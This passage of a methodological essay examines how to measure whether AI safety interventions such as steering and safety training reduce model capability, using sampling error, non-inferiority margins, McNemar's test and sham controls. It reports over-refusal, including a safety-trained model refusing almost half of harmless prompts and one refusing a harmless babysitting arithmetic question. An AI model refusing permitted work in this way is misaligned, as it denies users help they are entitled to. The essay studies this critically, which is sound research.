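Each GSM8K score came from 200 questions answered with written reasoning. For a model at 85%, Wang's rule gives a margin of about ±4.9 points on one such comparison. That is about as large as the whole drop from steering tone, which was 2 to 5 points in the uncompressed models. One subset would have shown very little, so Bhandari and Wade ran everything five times, each time with new questions and new example texts for calculating the steering direction. With three models at three precisions, this made 45 runs.

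After a first look at the results, they found that their extraction rule missed some correct answers because it did not accept a plain number at the end of an output. They added this format as a last resort for when the other patterns failed, and rescored every stored output from the 45 runs. The rescoring changed the marks of 1,644 answers, all from wrong to right, and they reviewed each change before accepting it.

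If each run covered six steering strengths, as the design implies, there were 54,000 answers in total, and 1,644 is about 3% of them. The old rule would then have lowered scores by 3 points on average, which is the largest difference the researchers had decided in advance to count as equivalent. The loss could have changed the conclusion only if it was uneven across the conditions being compared, because an equal loss would cancel out.

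The paper doesn't report the pooled results from before the correction, so the size of the shift is unknown, but the correction did return one excluded Llama run to the analysis. The plan was to exclude any run in which steering lowered the 16-bit model's score by 10 points or more at all of the set fractions. The Llama run met that criterion under the old extraction rule, which missed some correct answers. Once those answers counted, its loss fell below 10 points.

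With the corrected marks, the pooled extra cost for INT8 was −1.0 points, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to +0.7. A negative number means that steering lowered the compressed models' scores less than the uncompressed models' scores. The whole interval lies within the 3-point margin, so INT8 meets the study's definition of equivalence. The NF4 result, −1.7 points with an interval from −6.7 to +3.3, is inconclusive. Results for each individual model were also inconclusive at both precisions, even with five sets of 200 questions.

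"Equivalent" here means that 8-bit compression did not noticeably change how much steering reduced capability, not that steering left capability intact. Bhandari and Wade call the result descriptive because their plan required 12 combinations of model and behaviour for a formal test and they had three.

A compressed model can be worse than the original even if steering lowers its accuracy by only slightly more. NF4 lowered Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from about 54% to 35% before any steering. Steering then lowered accuracy by 8 points less in the compressed Mistral than in the 16-bit one, probably in part because the compressed model had less accuracy left to lose.

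### When the chosen strength makes the model collapse

Steering answer length caused a different problem. Models steered too strongly towards short answers wrote nothing, while those steered too strongly towards long answers kept writing until they reached the token limit. The original procedure found the largest change in length and then picked a steering strength part of the way there. The largest change was often the collapse to empty output, so the procedure picked a strength near the point where output became empty.

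Steering lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 8 points where fewer than 5% of outputs near the chosen strength failed in this way, and by 53 points where at least 30% did. Users would experience these failures, unlike the missed answers in the tone experiment, but the failures result from extreme steering, which a developer who wants slightly longer answers wouldn't need. After the researchers excluded strengths with more than 10% failures, the estimated drop for the 16-bit Qwen model was only 0.6 points. That figure is approximate because they had not measured GSM8K accuracy close to the new, lower strength and had to interpolate.

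### Why MMLU did not react to steering

Bhandari and Wade planned to measure capability with MMLU. They gave up on it as their main test when accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength, including strengths that clearly changed the models' behaviour.

The cause was a mismatch between the steering and the test. The paper's method changes the model's activations only at the last position in the text. When the model writes out a GSM8K solution, each new token becomes the last position, so the steering acts at every step and its effects can build up over hundreds of tokens. In the paper's MMLU test, the software reads the model's preferred letter from a single pass over the question, so the steering acts only once, in a middle layer, after the earlier layers have processed the whole question without it. The later layers can still use the unsteered activations from the rest of the question,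 and the preferred letter rarely changes.

To check this explanation, the researchers steered every position instead of only the last. MMLU accuracy then fell from 0.80 to 0.36, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The test could therefore detect damage, but only when the steering affected how the model processed the question.

Steering every position is a much stronger intervention than the original steering, so the drop to 0.36 does not estimate how much the original steering reduced capability. The flat line is not evidence that the original steering was harmless, either. A team that steers refusals at the last position and checks the result with this form of MMLU could report a safety cost of zero at almost any steering strength, and a larger sample of MMLU questions would only make that estimate look more precise.

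## How false utility changes lead to wrong conclusions about safety costs

A poor utility measurement can lead a team to report no safety cost for an intervention that reduces utility, or to report a cost that does not exist. The team may also credit an intervention with an improvement it did not produce, choose the wrong method from several, or fit a trade-off curve to noise. Ordinary measurement error is enough to cause any of these mistakes.

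### A cost that does not exist

Suppose a safety intervention leaves a model's ability exactly where it was, at 70%. A team tests the original and the changed model on 200 separately drawn questions each. The standard error of the difference is 4.6 points, so the changed model scores at least 5 points lower about 14% of the time. With four independent benchmarks of this kind, at least one of them shows such a drop about 45% of the time:

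1 − (1 − 0.14)⁴ ≈ 0.45

Using the same questions for both models makes false alarms much rarer, especially if few answers flip.

| Questions | False drop of 5 points or more on one benchmark | On at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each model | 14% | 45% |
| Same for both, 20% of answers flip | 6% | 21% |
| Same for both, 10% of answers flip | 1% | 5% |

A significance test limits the problem but doesn't remove it. At the usual 5% threshold, a harmless intervention still has about a 10% chance of showing a significant loss on at least one of four benchmarks.

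Some definitions of safety cost turn noise into a cost automatically. *SAVeR²*, a paper on safety training for reasoning models, counts any drop as a tax:

safety tax = max(0, performance before − performance after)

Performance in the formula means the true average over all prompts of a certain kind, but researchers only have measured scores. If the true change is zero, half of the measured changes are drops, which count as a tax, and the other half are gains, which count as zero. The average measured tax is 0.4 standard errors, or 1.8 points in the example with separate questions. Adding benchmarks doesn't lower this average, because gains counted as zero can't cancel the drops. A harmless intervention tested on five benchmarks would show a tax on at least one of them 97% of the time.

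### A real cost declared absent

The opposite mistake is to treat "no significant drop" as "no drop". Suppose an intervention lowers a model's true score by 3 points. If the original and modified models answer the same 200 questions and 10% of answers flip, the test detects the loss only 27% of the time. With separately drawn questions, it detects the loss about 10% of the time, and the modified model scores higher than the original in a quarter of cases.

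Small undetected losses can add up. Suppose a developer adds five safeguards one after another, each of which lowers the model's true score by 2 points, and checks each new version against the previous one with the same 200-question test. Each check has a 14% chance of detecting the loss. Almost half the time, none of the five checks detects a loss, although the model has lost 10 points in total.

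*SAVeR²* says that its method effectively eliminates the safety tax. Its main evidence is the average score on five benchmarks before and after training, for three models.

| Model size | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9 | 47.4 | +1.5 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | −0.7 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | +0.5 |

Wang's rule for paired comparisons gives each change a 95% margin of about ±4 points, mostly because AIME has only 30 problems. The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is thus compatible with a loss of almost 5 points. Its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, which is consistent with solving 66 of 166 problems before training and 56 afterwards. The margin on that difference is about ±7 points, so the drop may be due to chance, but it may also be a real loss of programming ability that is not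 visible in the average. The data support the claim that the method causes no very large loss of capability, but showing that it causes none would require an acceptable loss fixed in advance and a test precise enough to rule out anything larger.

### A supposed improvement

When a score rises after an intervention, researchers may look for a reason the intervention helped. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of steering a small model, Gemma-2-2B. They steered it towards anger, Christian evangelism or conspiracy theories, at strengths from 0 to 200, and checked its capability with MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

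With three of the four methods, weak steering slightly raised the MMLU-Pro score. Soo and colleagues suggest that the steering may have acted as "beneficial noise", similar to NEFTune, which improves fine-tuning by adding random noise to a model's inputs. Their own method, FGAA, did not raise the score, which they take as a sign that it steers more precisely.

The paper measured the effect on the first 10 questions of each of MMLU-Pro's 14 categories, or about 140 questions, each worth 0.7 points. If weak steering flips 5% of the answers, the 95% margin for one steering direction is ±3.7 points. Averaging over the three directions narrows it only to about ±3.0, because all three comparisons use the same unsteered score. The paper plots the rise but gives no figure for it, but a slight increase would probably lie within that margin.

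The rise seen with three methods could still be due to chance, because they all share one baseline. Suppose weak steering has no effect on the average score and only changes answers to questions on which the model was almost undecided. The unsteered score and the four steered scores are then like five draws from the same distribution, so the unsteered score is equally likely to take any of the five ranks. It has a two-in-five chance of ranking last or second to last, and in either case at least three of the four methods appear to improve the model. Looking at several weak steering strengths makes such a chance result more likely.

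The noise explanation has other problems. NEFTune adds noise during training, whereas these methods push a finished model in a fixed direction. Soo and colleagues mention no similar rise on their 285 MMLU questions. If noise did help, random directions of the same strength should help too, which would be easy to test. Soo and colleagues do say that the observation needs further investigation. Until someone reproduces the rise on new questions, its absence under FGAA is not evidence that FGAA is more precise.

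A larger test would not have prevented every false improvement. In the vSkipper audit, a modified model gained 5.3 points on the full set of 1,319 GSM8K questions only because one extraction rule suited its answers better.

### Choosing the best of eight methods

Choosing the method with the lowest measured cost favors methods that were lucky. Suppose a team compares eight safety methods that all truly cost 3 points, and each measured cost has an independent standard error of 3.2 points, about what 200 questions give. The best of eight results will on average be 1.42 standard errors better than the truth:

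expected best result = −3 + 1.42 × 3.2 ≈ +1.5 points

The team would expect its winner to show a gain of about one and a half points. If another group then tests the winner on new questions, it will probably find a loss of around 3 points, and may wrongly suspect that its own set-up is different.

All eight methods are usually tested on the same questions and compared with the same original model, so their errors are correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, the best of the eight measured changes is expected to be close to zero. A method that actually lowers the score by 3 points then appears to leave it unchanged.

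Messing uses the same calculation for leaderboards, where developers can submit many versions of a model and publish only the best. If a developer submits 27 versions and one language model judges the answers with one prompt, the top-scoring version gains an expected 56 Elo points from luck alone. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduces this to 32 points.

Choosing the method with the highest score can also miss a better one. If one of the eight methods doesn't lower the true score and the other seven each lower it by 3 points, with independent errors, the harmless method ranks first only about 37% of the time. Even with two methods that lower the true score by 2 and 4 points, a comparison on the same 200 questions ranks them in the wrong order about 19% of the time if 10% of the answers flip.

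Comparisons between versions of one method have the same weakness. The training method in *SAVeR²* removes the part of each safety update that would work against reasoning. To show that this step helps, the paper reports that a version trained without it scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench difference is two problems out of 166. The MATH-500 difference is about as large as its margin of ±2.4 points, which doesn't include variation between training runs. The step may well work, but these two results are weak evidence that it does.

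### A trade-off curve drawn by chance

Researchers often plot the safety and utility of each version of a model, then draw a line through the *Pareto frontier*, the versions that no other version beats on both measures. The line is supposed to show how much utility a model loses with each further gain in safety.

This line slopes downwards even if there is no trade-off, because any version that scores lower than another on both measures is left off it. Suppose eight versions are equally safe and equally useful, and their measured scores differ only by chance. On average, 2.7 of them will be on the frontier, and seven times out of eight there will be at least two, since the chance that the same version scores highest on both measures is only one in eight. A reader would then wrongly conclude that greater safety reduces utility.

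A curve can also look flat because the test is too small. Soo and colleagues conclude that steering strengths below 50 largely preserve the model's capabilities. But their MMLU subset of 285 questions has a minimum detectable effect of about 5 points if 10% of the answers flip. A steady loss of 3 or 4 points at a strength of 50 could easily look like no loss. They also used a more sensitive measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It began to worsen noticeably at a strength of about 40.

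The choice of settings also affects the apparent shape. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety training does less damage if it changes only some of a model's attention heads. These components determine which earlier words the model uses. Each head received a conflict score, which combines how strongly safety and utility training pull it in opposite directions with how much the model's utility depends on it. They then trained different shares of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, starting with the lowest-scoring heads.

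| Share of heads trained | Average utility |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1 |
| 25% | 61.3 |
| 50% | 57.9 |
| 75% | 56.0 |
| 100% | 36.8 |

Cai and colleagues call training 25% of the heads the "sweet spot", but they didn't train any smaller share. Their results show only that utility fell as they trained more heads. Training 10% might have reduced utility less and made the model just as safe.

### Dividing the cost by the safety gain

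To compare methods that differ in both safety and utility, Cai and colleagues combine the two changes in a *utility cost ratio*:

utility cost ratio = max(0, (utility before − utility after) / (safety after − safety before + ε))

The small number ε prevents division by exactly zero. When the lowest-conflict quarter of Llama's heads was trained, utility fell by 4.8 points and safety rose by 25.4, so the ratio is 0.19, or about a fifth of a point of utility lost for each point of safety gained.

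The ratio of utility cost to safety gain becomes unstable when the safety gain is small compared with its error. Suppose an intervention truly costs 3 points of utility and raises the share of safe answers from 50% to 60%, a ratio of 0.3. The standard error is about 3.2 points for the cost with 200 utility questions, and 5.7 points for the safety gain with 150 harmful prompts per model. Errors of this size are common, and overestimating the cost and underestimating the gain by one standard error each would raise the ratio to about 1.4.

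| Case | Measured cost | Measured safety gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 3.0 | 10.0 | 0.30 |
| Cost too high, safety gain too low | 6.2 | 4.3 | 1.44 |
| Cost too low, safety gain too high | −0.2 | 15.7 | 0 |

In this example, a measured safety gain of 10 points is less than two standard errors from zero, so the true gain could be zero. As the gain approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, so it has no finite 95% interval. The number ε doesn't solve this, because a gain of just 0.1 points still makes the ratio very large.

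The formula can give its best possible ratio, zero, to a method that makes a model both less useful and less safe. In the *Safety Tax* experiments, SafeChain training lowered the model LIMO32B's GPQA score by 8.1 points and raised its rate of harmful answers by 1 point. Dividing a loss of 8.1 by a safety gain of −1 gives −8.1, which the formula replaces with zero.

The inverse ratio, safety gained per point of utility lost, is unstable when the utility loss is small. If safety improves by 25 points and utility drops by one question out of 200, or 0.5 points, the ratio is 50. If utility drops by two questions the ratio is 25, and if it doesn't drop at all the ratio is undefined.

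Cai and colleagues mostly avoid the problem of small denominators. They tested safety on 4,159 prompts, and safety rose by at least 12 points in every run for which they list a ratio. But setting negative costs to zero hides gains that need checking. When they combined their approach with PCGrad, a method that removes conflicts between training goals, Mistral 7B gained between about 4.5 and 6.5 points on MMLU in all four versions, which would appear as an MMLU cost of zero. They used all 14,042 questions, so sampling error can't explain the gains. The prompt asked for a single letter, and perhaps the trained models followed that instruction more often.

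Cai and colleagues also use the ratios as evidence that the conflict scores predict damage. They divided each model's heads into four equal groups by conflict score, trained each group separately, and compared the average conflict score with the resulting ratio. The correlation was 0.95 for Llama and Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen, but each correlation rests on only four points. For four points from two unrelated, normally distributed quantities, all correlations between −1 and 1 are equally likely, so a value of at least 0.73 occurs 13.5% of the time and one of at least 0.95 occurs 2.5% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain high correlations in all three models. For Qwen, however, the pattern changed when the conflict scores were calculated from 100 MMLU questions instead of 500. Training the highest-conflict quarter then left Qwen's GSM8K score at 86.8%, the best of the four groups, compared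 with 36.2% when 500 questions were used.

*SAVeR²* instead combines safety and utility using their harmonic mean. For its 7-billion-parameter model, this mean rose from 52.7 to 76.3, almost entirely because safety improved. If the model's utility had been another 5 points lower, the mean would still have been 72.8, ahead of every competing method in the comparison. Such a score can show that a method does well on safety and utility together, but it is a poor measure of the safety cost.

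### Errors in the safety score

The safety gain in these ratios and curves is itself a difference between two uncertain measurements. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reports that common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Many studies use even fewer, sometimes 40 or 50, often with no explanation of how the prompts were chosen. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Even if all 40 attacks in a test fail, almost 9% of similar attacks could still succeed.

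Measured attack success also depends on details of the set-up. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B under several reasonable configurations, with differences such as number format and the template that wraps the user's message. With a system message, the attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of the prompts, compared with 47% without one.

Researchers also usually rely on another language model to judge whether answers in a safety test are harmful. Messing had three such judges rate 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety score. Disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%, and differences in how the wording of the judging prompt affected each judge's ratings accounted for 12.4%. Most of the answers were clearly safe, so the disagreement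 was concentrated in a few borderline cases. Like Messing's MMLU figures, these percentages depend on the study's design, and they would be smaller with more judges.

The 43.8% is the safety score of a set of answers, not a change in safety. If a judge is equally biased on both models, the bias cancels out when their scores are compared, but judges are not always equally strict with different models. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than 5 million outputs and found that the gap between the attack success rates the judges gave varied by model, reaching 24 points, even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. Safety training changes how a model writes its answers, so it can change how strictly a judge scores them, just as it can change what an extraction rule finds.

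Such an error can reverse a ranking. Training the lowest-conflict quarter of Llama's heads gave a ratio of 0.19, while training a random quarter gave 0.30. If the judge had overstated the low-conflict version's safety gain by 10 points but measured the random version correctly, the corrected ratio would be 0.31 and the advantage would disappear. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a 10-point bias is well within the range that Beyer and colleagues observed.

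The choice of safety benchmark adds further uncertainty. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ranked twelve models on four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as web browsers. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10, where identical rankings score 1 and four unrelated ones average 0.25. Some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between the models, since the benchmarks cover different risks and a model can resist one but not another. Still, a trade-off curve drawn with one of these benchmarks may not hold for another.

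### Whether large effects escape these problems

One could object that this matters only for small changes. Beyer and colleagues grant that a small test set can show that a method works if the effect is large enough. Large changes in utility are also detectable with a small test set. A 20-point drop on 200 questions is more than four standard errors, even if each model gets different questions.

Cai and colleagues found a far larger drop than that. After safety training on all its attention heads, Llama's score on 500 GSM8K questions fell from 87.4% to 20.8%, or 333 fewer correct answers. Sampling error can't explain this. Variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the whole drop either, though it's hard to tell how well the study averaged it out. The paper describes its results as averages over three training runs. With 500 questions, a single run always gives a multiple of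 0.2%, while an average of three runs does so only about a third of the time. Of the 24 GSM8K and MATH scores in the main comparison of trained models, 19 are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that many may come from a single run.

Even when a large drop is certain, its cause can be unclear. In the examples Cai and colleagues print, the fully trained model no longer writes out its reasoning. Asked how many frogs live in two lakes, it answers 66 instead of 81. For another problem it gives only the number 80, which is correct. It refuses to calculate what someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting. The models were told to put the final answer in a box, and the paper doesn't report how many answers the marking program failed to find. The drop could therefore combine lost reasoning, correct answers without a box, and refusals. After the same training, Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 91.0% to 24.2%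 while its MMLU score fell by less than 1 point, which also suggests that something other than general ability changed.

The objection about sample size therefore doesn't apply to large effects, but the one about marking still does. Most disputes are about smaller effects. Developers of new safety methods usually claim that their method barely reduces capability, or reduces it by a few points less than a competitor's does, and small subsets can't measure such differences.

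### Whether ordinary benchmarks miss the main cost

A more serious objection is that tests of mathematics and general knowledge are the wrong way to measure safety costs. Safety training mainly teaches a model when to refuse, and few algebra questions resemble requests it should refuse. On this view, the main safety cost is *over-refusal*, which means rejecting harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones.

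Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, make this argument and measure the cost with harmless prompts that sound sensitive. They compared four large models with versions from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. Another language model judged which answer was more helpful, and they measured the cost as how often it preferred the version without refusals. Two equally good models would score 50% if the judge never declared a tie, so this score is not a percentage of lost utility.

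On the hardest prompts, refusals explained most of the difference between languages. On two easier sets they explained much less, because the safety-trained model often did answer but gave fewer practical details or covered less of the subject. A count of refusals or a multiple-choice test would miss this loss. Yoon and colleagues also found that Qwen3's low safety cost in several languages other than English was misleading, because its safety training had also done less to prevent harmful answers in those languages.

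In *SAVeR²*, safety training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average refusal rate on harmless prompts from 4.7% to 47.7% across three over-refusal tests. The trained model's safety scores match those of the model in the paper's main comparison, so the two are almost certainly the same. In that comparison, the model's average on ordinary benchmarks fell by only 0.7 points. Those benchmarks therefore showed little loss, even though the model refused almost half of the harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced the refusal rate to 22.3%, but average safety also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%.

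The objection is right that many studies of defenses report capability benchmarks but no over-refusal test, as Beyer and colleagues note. In the survey by Li and colleagues, only one of 40 agent benchmarks explicitly measured over-refusal, and 24 measured safety alone.

But over-refusal tests still have measurement problems. Yoon and colleagues used 100 prompts from each of three sets per language, which gives a margin of error of up to about ±6 points for one model in one language. For one version of Qwen3, the safety cost in Chinese was 1.8 points lower than in English, a difference that a test of this size can't distinguish from zero. The rise in refusals from 4.7% to 47.7% in *SAVeR²* is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but smaller differences between methods could be. A language model also has to judge the answers, which introduces bias.

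Over-refusal tests can't replace ordinary benchmarks either, because they don't show whether a model can still answer chemistry questions or reason through long problems. Ordinary benchmarks can also include questions that a model wrongly refuses. The babysitting question that Llama refused came from GSM8K, where the refusal would normally be scored as an arithmetic mistake.

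## How to measure a safety cost that can be told from noise

A team can test arithmetic and over-refusal in the same way, because each model's answer to every question is marked right or wrong. The statistical tools are old and simple, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, concludes that evaluators adopt them unevenly. A sound measurement has eight steps.

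1. *Fix the largest acceptable loss.* This is the *non-inferiority margin*. The team writes it down before testing, because afterwards it could pick a margin that the result happens to meet. For a model that answers 90% of questions correctly, losing 2 points means a fifth more wrong answers, while for a model at 50% it means only 4% more. A team that adds several safeguards should compare each new version with the original model, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed.
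2. *Choose the number of questions* from the margin and the expected share of flips.
3. *Give both models the same questions*, with the same solved examples and token limit.
4. *Save every output*, together with its mark and the reason the model stopped. The next three steps depend on this.
5. *Count parse failures, cut-off outputs and refusals for each model separately.* *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) lists the share of outputs that hit the token limit for every combination of model and language. The limit cut off more outputs in languages such as Amharic, which one overall average would have hidden.
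6. *Rescore the outputs with a second extraction rule* that makes different mistakes, such as a combined rule. If the size or sign of the change depends on the rule, the rule needs repair first.
7. *Read a sample of flips*, both losses and gains, without knowing which model wrote which answer.
8. *Repeat answers or training as the claim requires.* A claim about a training method needs several trained models.

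### Showing that a cost is small

A test may find no loss because there is none or because it has too few questions. To show that a safeguard reduces capability only slightly, a team needs a *non-inferiority test*, which assumes that the loss is at least as large as the margin and checks whether the data rule this out. They do if the whole confidence interval for the change lies above minus the margin.

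Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested whether a steering method that shortens the written reasoning of Qwen3 models lowers their accuracy. The method was meant to save computing time, not to improve safety, but the accuracy question is the same. Before testing, Vitenko set a margin of 2 points, so the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy had to stay above −2. The results for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, include all four combinations of whether a loss was detected and whether any loss was shown to be within the margin.

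| Method and questions | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) | Loss found | Loss shown to be under 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison direction, 997 easy GSM8K questions | −0.30 (−0.72 to +0.12) | no | yes |
| VERS, the same 997 questions | −0.78 (−1.29 to −0.27) | yes | yes |
| VERS, the other 322 GSM8K questions | −0.16 (−2.25 to +1.86) | no | no |
| VERS, MATH-500 | −3.05 (−4.40 to −1.70) | yes | no |

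The smallest measured change in the table, −0.16 points, fails the non-inferiority test because 322 questions leave too much uncertainty. A paper that reported only significance would describe both this result and the −0.30 as "no significant loss". The −0.78 is a real loss that the team had agreed to accept.

### How many questions a margin requires

Suppose the team accepts a 5% risk of passing a model whose loss equals the margin. The measured change then has to lie at least 1.645 standard errors above minus the margin, which is the same as requiring the lower end of a 90% interval to clear it. For a model with no true loss to pass 80% of the time, the margin has to be another 0.84 standard errors wider, or 2.49 in total. With √(d/n) as the standard error, this gives

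n ≈ 6.18 × d / m²

where d is the share of questions that flip and m is the margin written as a fraction. For a 2-point margin and 10% flips, n is 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 1,550.

| Margin | Flips on 10% of questions | Flips on 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 questions | 500 questions |
| 3 points | 690 | 1,370 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 3,100 |
| 1 point | 6,200 | 12,400 |

With 200 questions and 10% flips, a harmless safeguard would pass a 2-point margin only 23% of the time. The table assumes that the true loss is zero. If the true loss is 1 point, distinguishing it from a 2-point loss at 10% flips takes 6,200 questions instead of 1,550. Vitenko's 95% interval is stricter than the 90% interval used for the table and needs about 27% more questions.

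These calculations resemble those for the minimum detectable effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) applied that concept to language-processing models before today's chatbots existed.

Planning from the two expected scores instead of the flips makes it easy to underestimate how many questions a test needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the example of two models that score 65% and 60% and whose marks have a correlation of 0.3. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes 1,028 shared questions. A shortcut that counts the random variation in only one model's marks gives 515, about half the number needed.

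### A two-point margin on hard problems

VERS lowered accuracy on the full GSM8K test by 0.82 points (interval −1.42 to −0.21), so it passed. The interval is narrow for 1,319 questions partly because the model answered each question four times.

The pass did not extend to harder problems. On MATH-500, accuracy on the five difficulty levels changed by 0.0, −0.8, −1.0, −2.0 and −8.2 points, from easiest to hardest. Vitenko then tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters on 128 competition problems, with eight answers per problem. VERS lost 3.2 to 7.0 points depending on the model, and none of the intervals included zero. Vitenko also ran several competing methods on the two smaller models, and no configuration of any method was non-inferior.

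For the competing methods, this result partly reflects the test's limited precision. One of them lost 2.4 points on the 8-billion-parameter model, and its interval still included zero, so the interval probably extended about as far below the estimate. With an interval that wide, even a measured change of exactly zero would have missed the 2-point margin. The experiment shows that VERS damages performance on hard problems, but it could hardly have shown that a harmless method stays within the margin.

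### McNemar's test on a table of flips

Suppose a team sets a margin of 5 points and gives a model 500 questions before and after a safety intervention. To check for any loss at all, the team can use *McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

| | Changed model right | Changed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model right** | 352 | 31 |
| **Original model wrong** | 14 | 103 |

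The score falls from 76.6% to 73.2%, a loss of 3.4 points. McNemar's test uses only the 31 losses and the 14 gains:

(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains) = 17² / 45 ≈ 6.4

If the intervention had no effect on average, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the loss is statistically significant. With few flips, the exact coin-toss version of the test is more reliable. It gives a 1.6% probability of a split at least as uneven as 31 to 14 in either direction.

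The same counts give the interval for the non-inferiority test. The standard error of the paired difference is 1.33 points, so the 90% interval runs from a loss of 5.6 points to a loss of 1.2. There is a loss, but the team can't yet claim it is under 5 points.

Now suppose someone reads the 45 flips. In 12 of the 31 losses, the changed model gave the right answer and the extraction rule missed it. In 2 of the 14 gains, the rule missed a right answer from the original model. That leaves 19 losses and 12 gains, a net loss of 1.4 points with an interval from −3.2 to +0.4. The loss is no longer significant, and the result passes the 5-point margin. If the reader had checked only the losses, the correction would have favored the changed model. Reading the flips also won't reveal right answers that the rule missed on questions where both models scored 0. The team should therefore apply any repaired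 rule to all 1,000 outputs.

The exact and approximate versions of McNemar's test can give different verdicts near the threshold, so a team should choose one in advance. For two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, Kotawala got a probability of 4.9% from the approximate version and 5.4% from the exact one. The test also assumes that questions are independent. In another of Kotawala's comparisons, two models were 6.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro, and 432 questions seemed enough to detect the gap. But the gap came largely from certain subjects, and correcting for clustering by subject raised the number to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

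### Ties on 221 questions

McNemar's test can't show that two models are equally good, though researchers sometimes use it that way. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026; first released in October 2025) presents a method for choosing among several candidate answers. The method scores each candidate for helpfulness and risk, then looks for the most helpful choice whose expected risk stays under a cap. The paper compares it with six other selection rules on five models. One test was HHH, a set of 221 multiple-choice questions about helpful, honest and harmless answers.

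Of the 30 comparisons on HHH, 26 were not statistically significant. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh treat these as ties, so they are careful not to claim that their method is better there. But they also conclude that the method improves safety "without degrading helpfulness", and ties don't support that claim any more than they support a claim of superiority.

Their flip counts show how large a loss is still possible when two methods appear tied. With Llama-2-13B, Safety Game was right on 23 questions that one rival rule got wrong, and wrong on 38 that the rival got right, a difference of −6.8 points with a 95% interval from −13.7 to +0.1. In the closest tie, the counts were 41 and 42, and a loss of 8.5 points is still within the interval. At a flip rate of 28%, as in the first comparison, a test with 221 questions can reliably rule out only losses larger than about 9 points. Ruling out losses larger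 than 2 points would take about 4,300 questions.

The study's closest baseline to an unmodified model is a rule that picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Against this rule, Safety Game had more gains than losses on four models. On the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, it had 31 gains and 56 losses, a significant loss of 11 points. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute that model's poor results to how unreliably it scores its own candidate answers. The evidence doesn't suggest a general loss of helpfulness, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. HHH also rewards harmlessness, so its scores don't measure helpfulness alone.

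### Sham controls

A *sham control* is a comparison that leaves out the safety content and keeps everything else as similar as possible, like a sham operation in medicine. The simplest version is to run the unchanged model twice.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) contains such a rerun. On one set of 18 flawed items, the model Opus 5 rejected 9 in the first run and 8 in the second, but its verdict changed on seven items. If a safety intervention had come between the runs, someone might have blamed it for those changes. On the matching set of 18 sound items, no verdicts changed, so the amount of noise depends heavily on how undecided the model is.

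Vitenko ran the unsteered 1.7-billion-parameter model twice on the same 400 MATH questions, with four answers per question, and it scored 91.4% and 90.2%. The measured loss from VERS was 3.1 points in one experiment and 2.1 in the other. The two runs of the unchanged model differed by 1.2 points, which is more than half of a 2-point margin.

A rerun also checks the statistical test, because a valid test should rarely show a loss when nothing has changed. Kübler and colleagues applied their version of McNemar's test to changes that in theory leave a model's results identical, such as faster software. Rounding still flipped some results, but the test did not flag these changes as harmful.

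A rerun isolates evaluation noise, but to tell whether a loss comes from the safety content or from disturbing the model at all, the team also needs to test an equally strong change with no safety purpose. Vitenko steered the model in three random directions, with the same strength and at the same places as VERS. Accuracy on MATH-500 changed by 0.00 to +0.35 points with the random directions and by −3.05 points with VERS, so the loss came from the particular direction VERS uses rather than the strength of the steering.

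*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a control that more closely imitates a real steering direction. A common steering method subtracts the model's average activations on examples without a concept from those on examples with it. The control applies the same method to the same examples but splits them at random, which removes the link to the concept. Because two random groups have nearly the same average, the resulting direction is very short, and a team has to lengthen it to match the strength of the real one.

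For a fine-tune on refusals, the sham could be the same number of training steps on ordinary requests with ordinary answers. If both versions lose 4 points, further training is the likely cause, and gentler training settings might avoid the loss. Those 4 points still count toward the safety cost of the model the team ships, because users lose them whatever the cause. A sham also doesn't catch every marking error. If only the refusal training changes how the model ends its answers, the extraction rule will fail on that version alone.

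### Repeated answers or new questions

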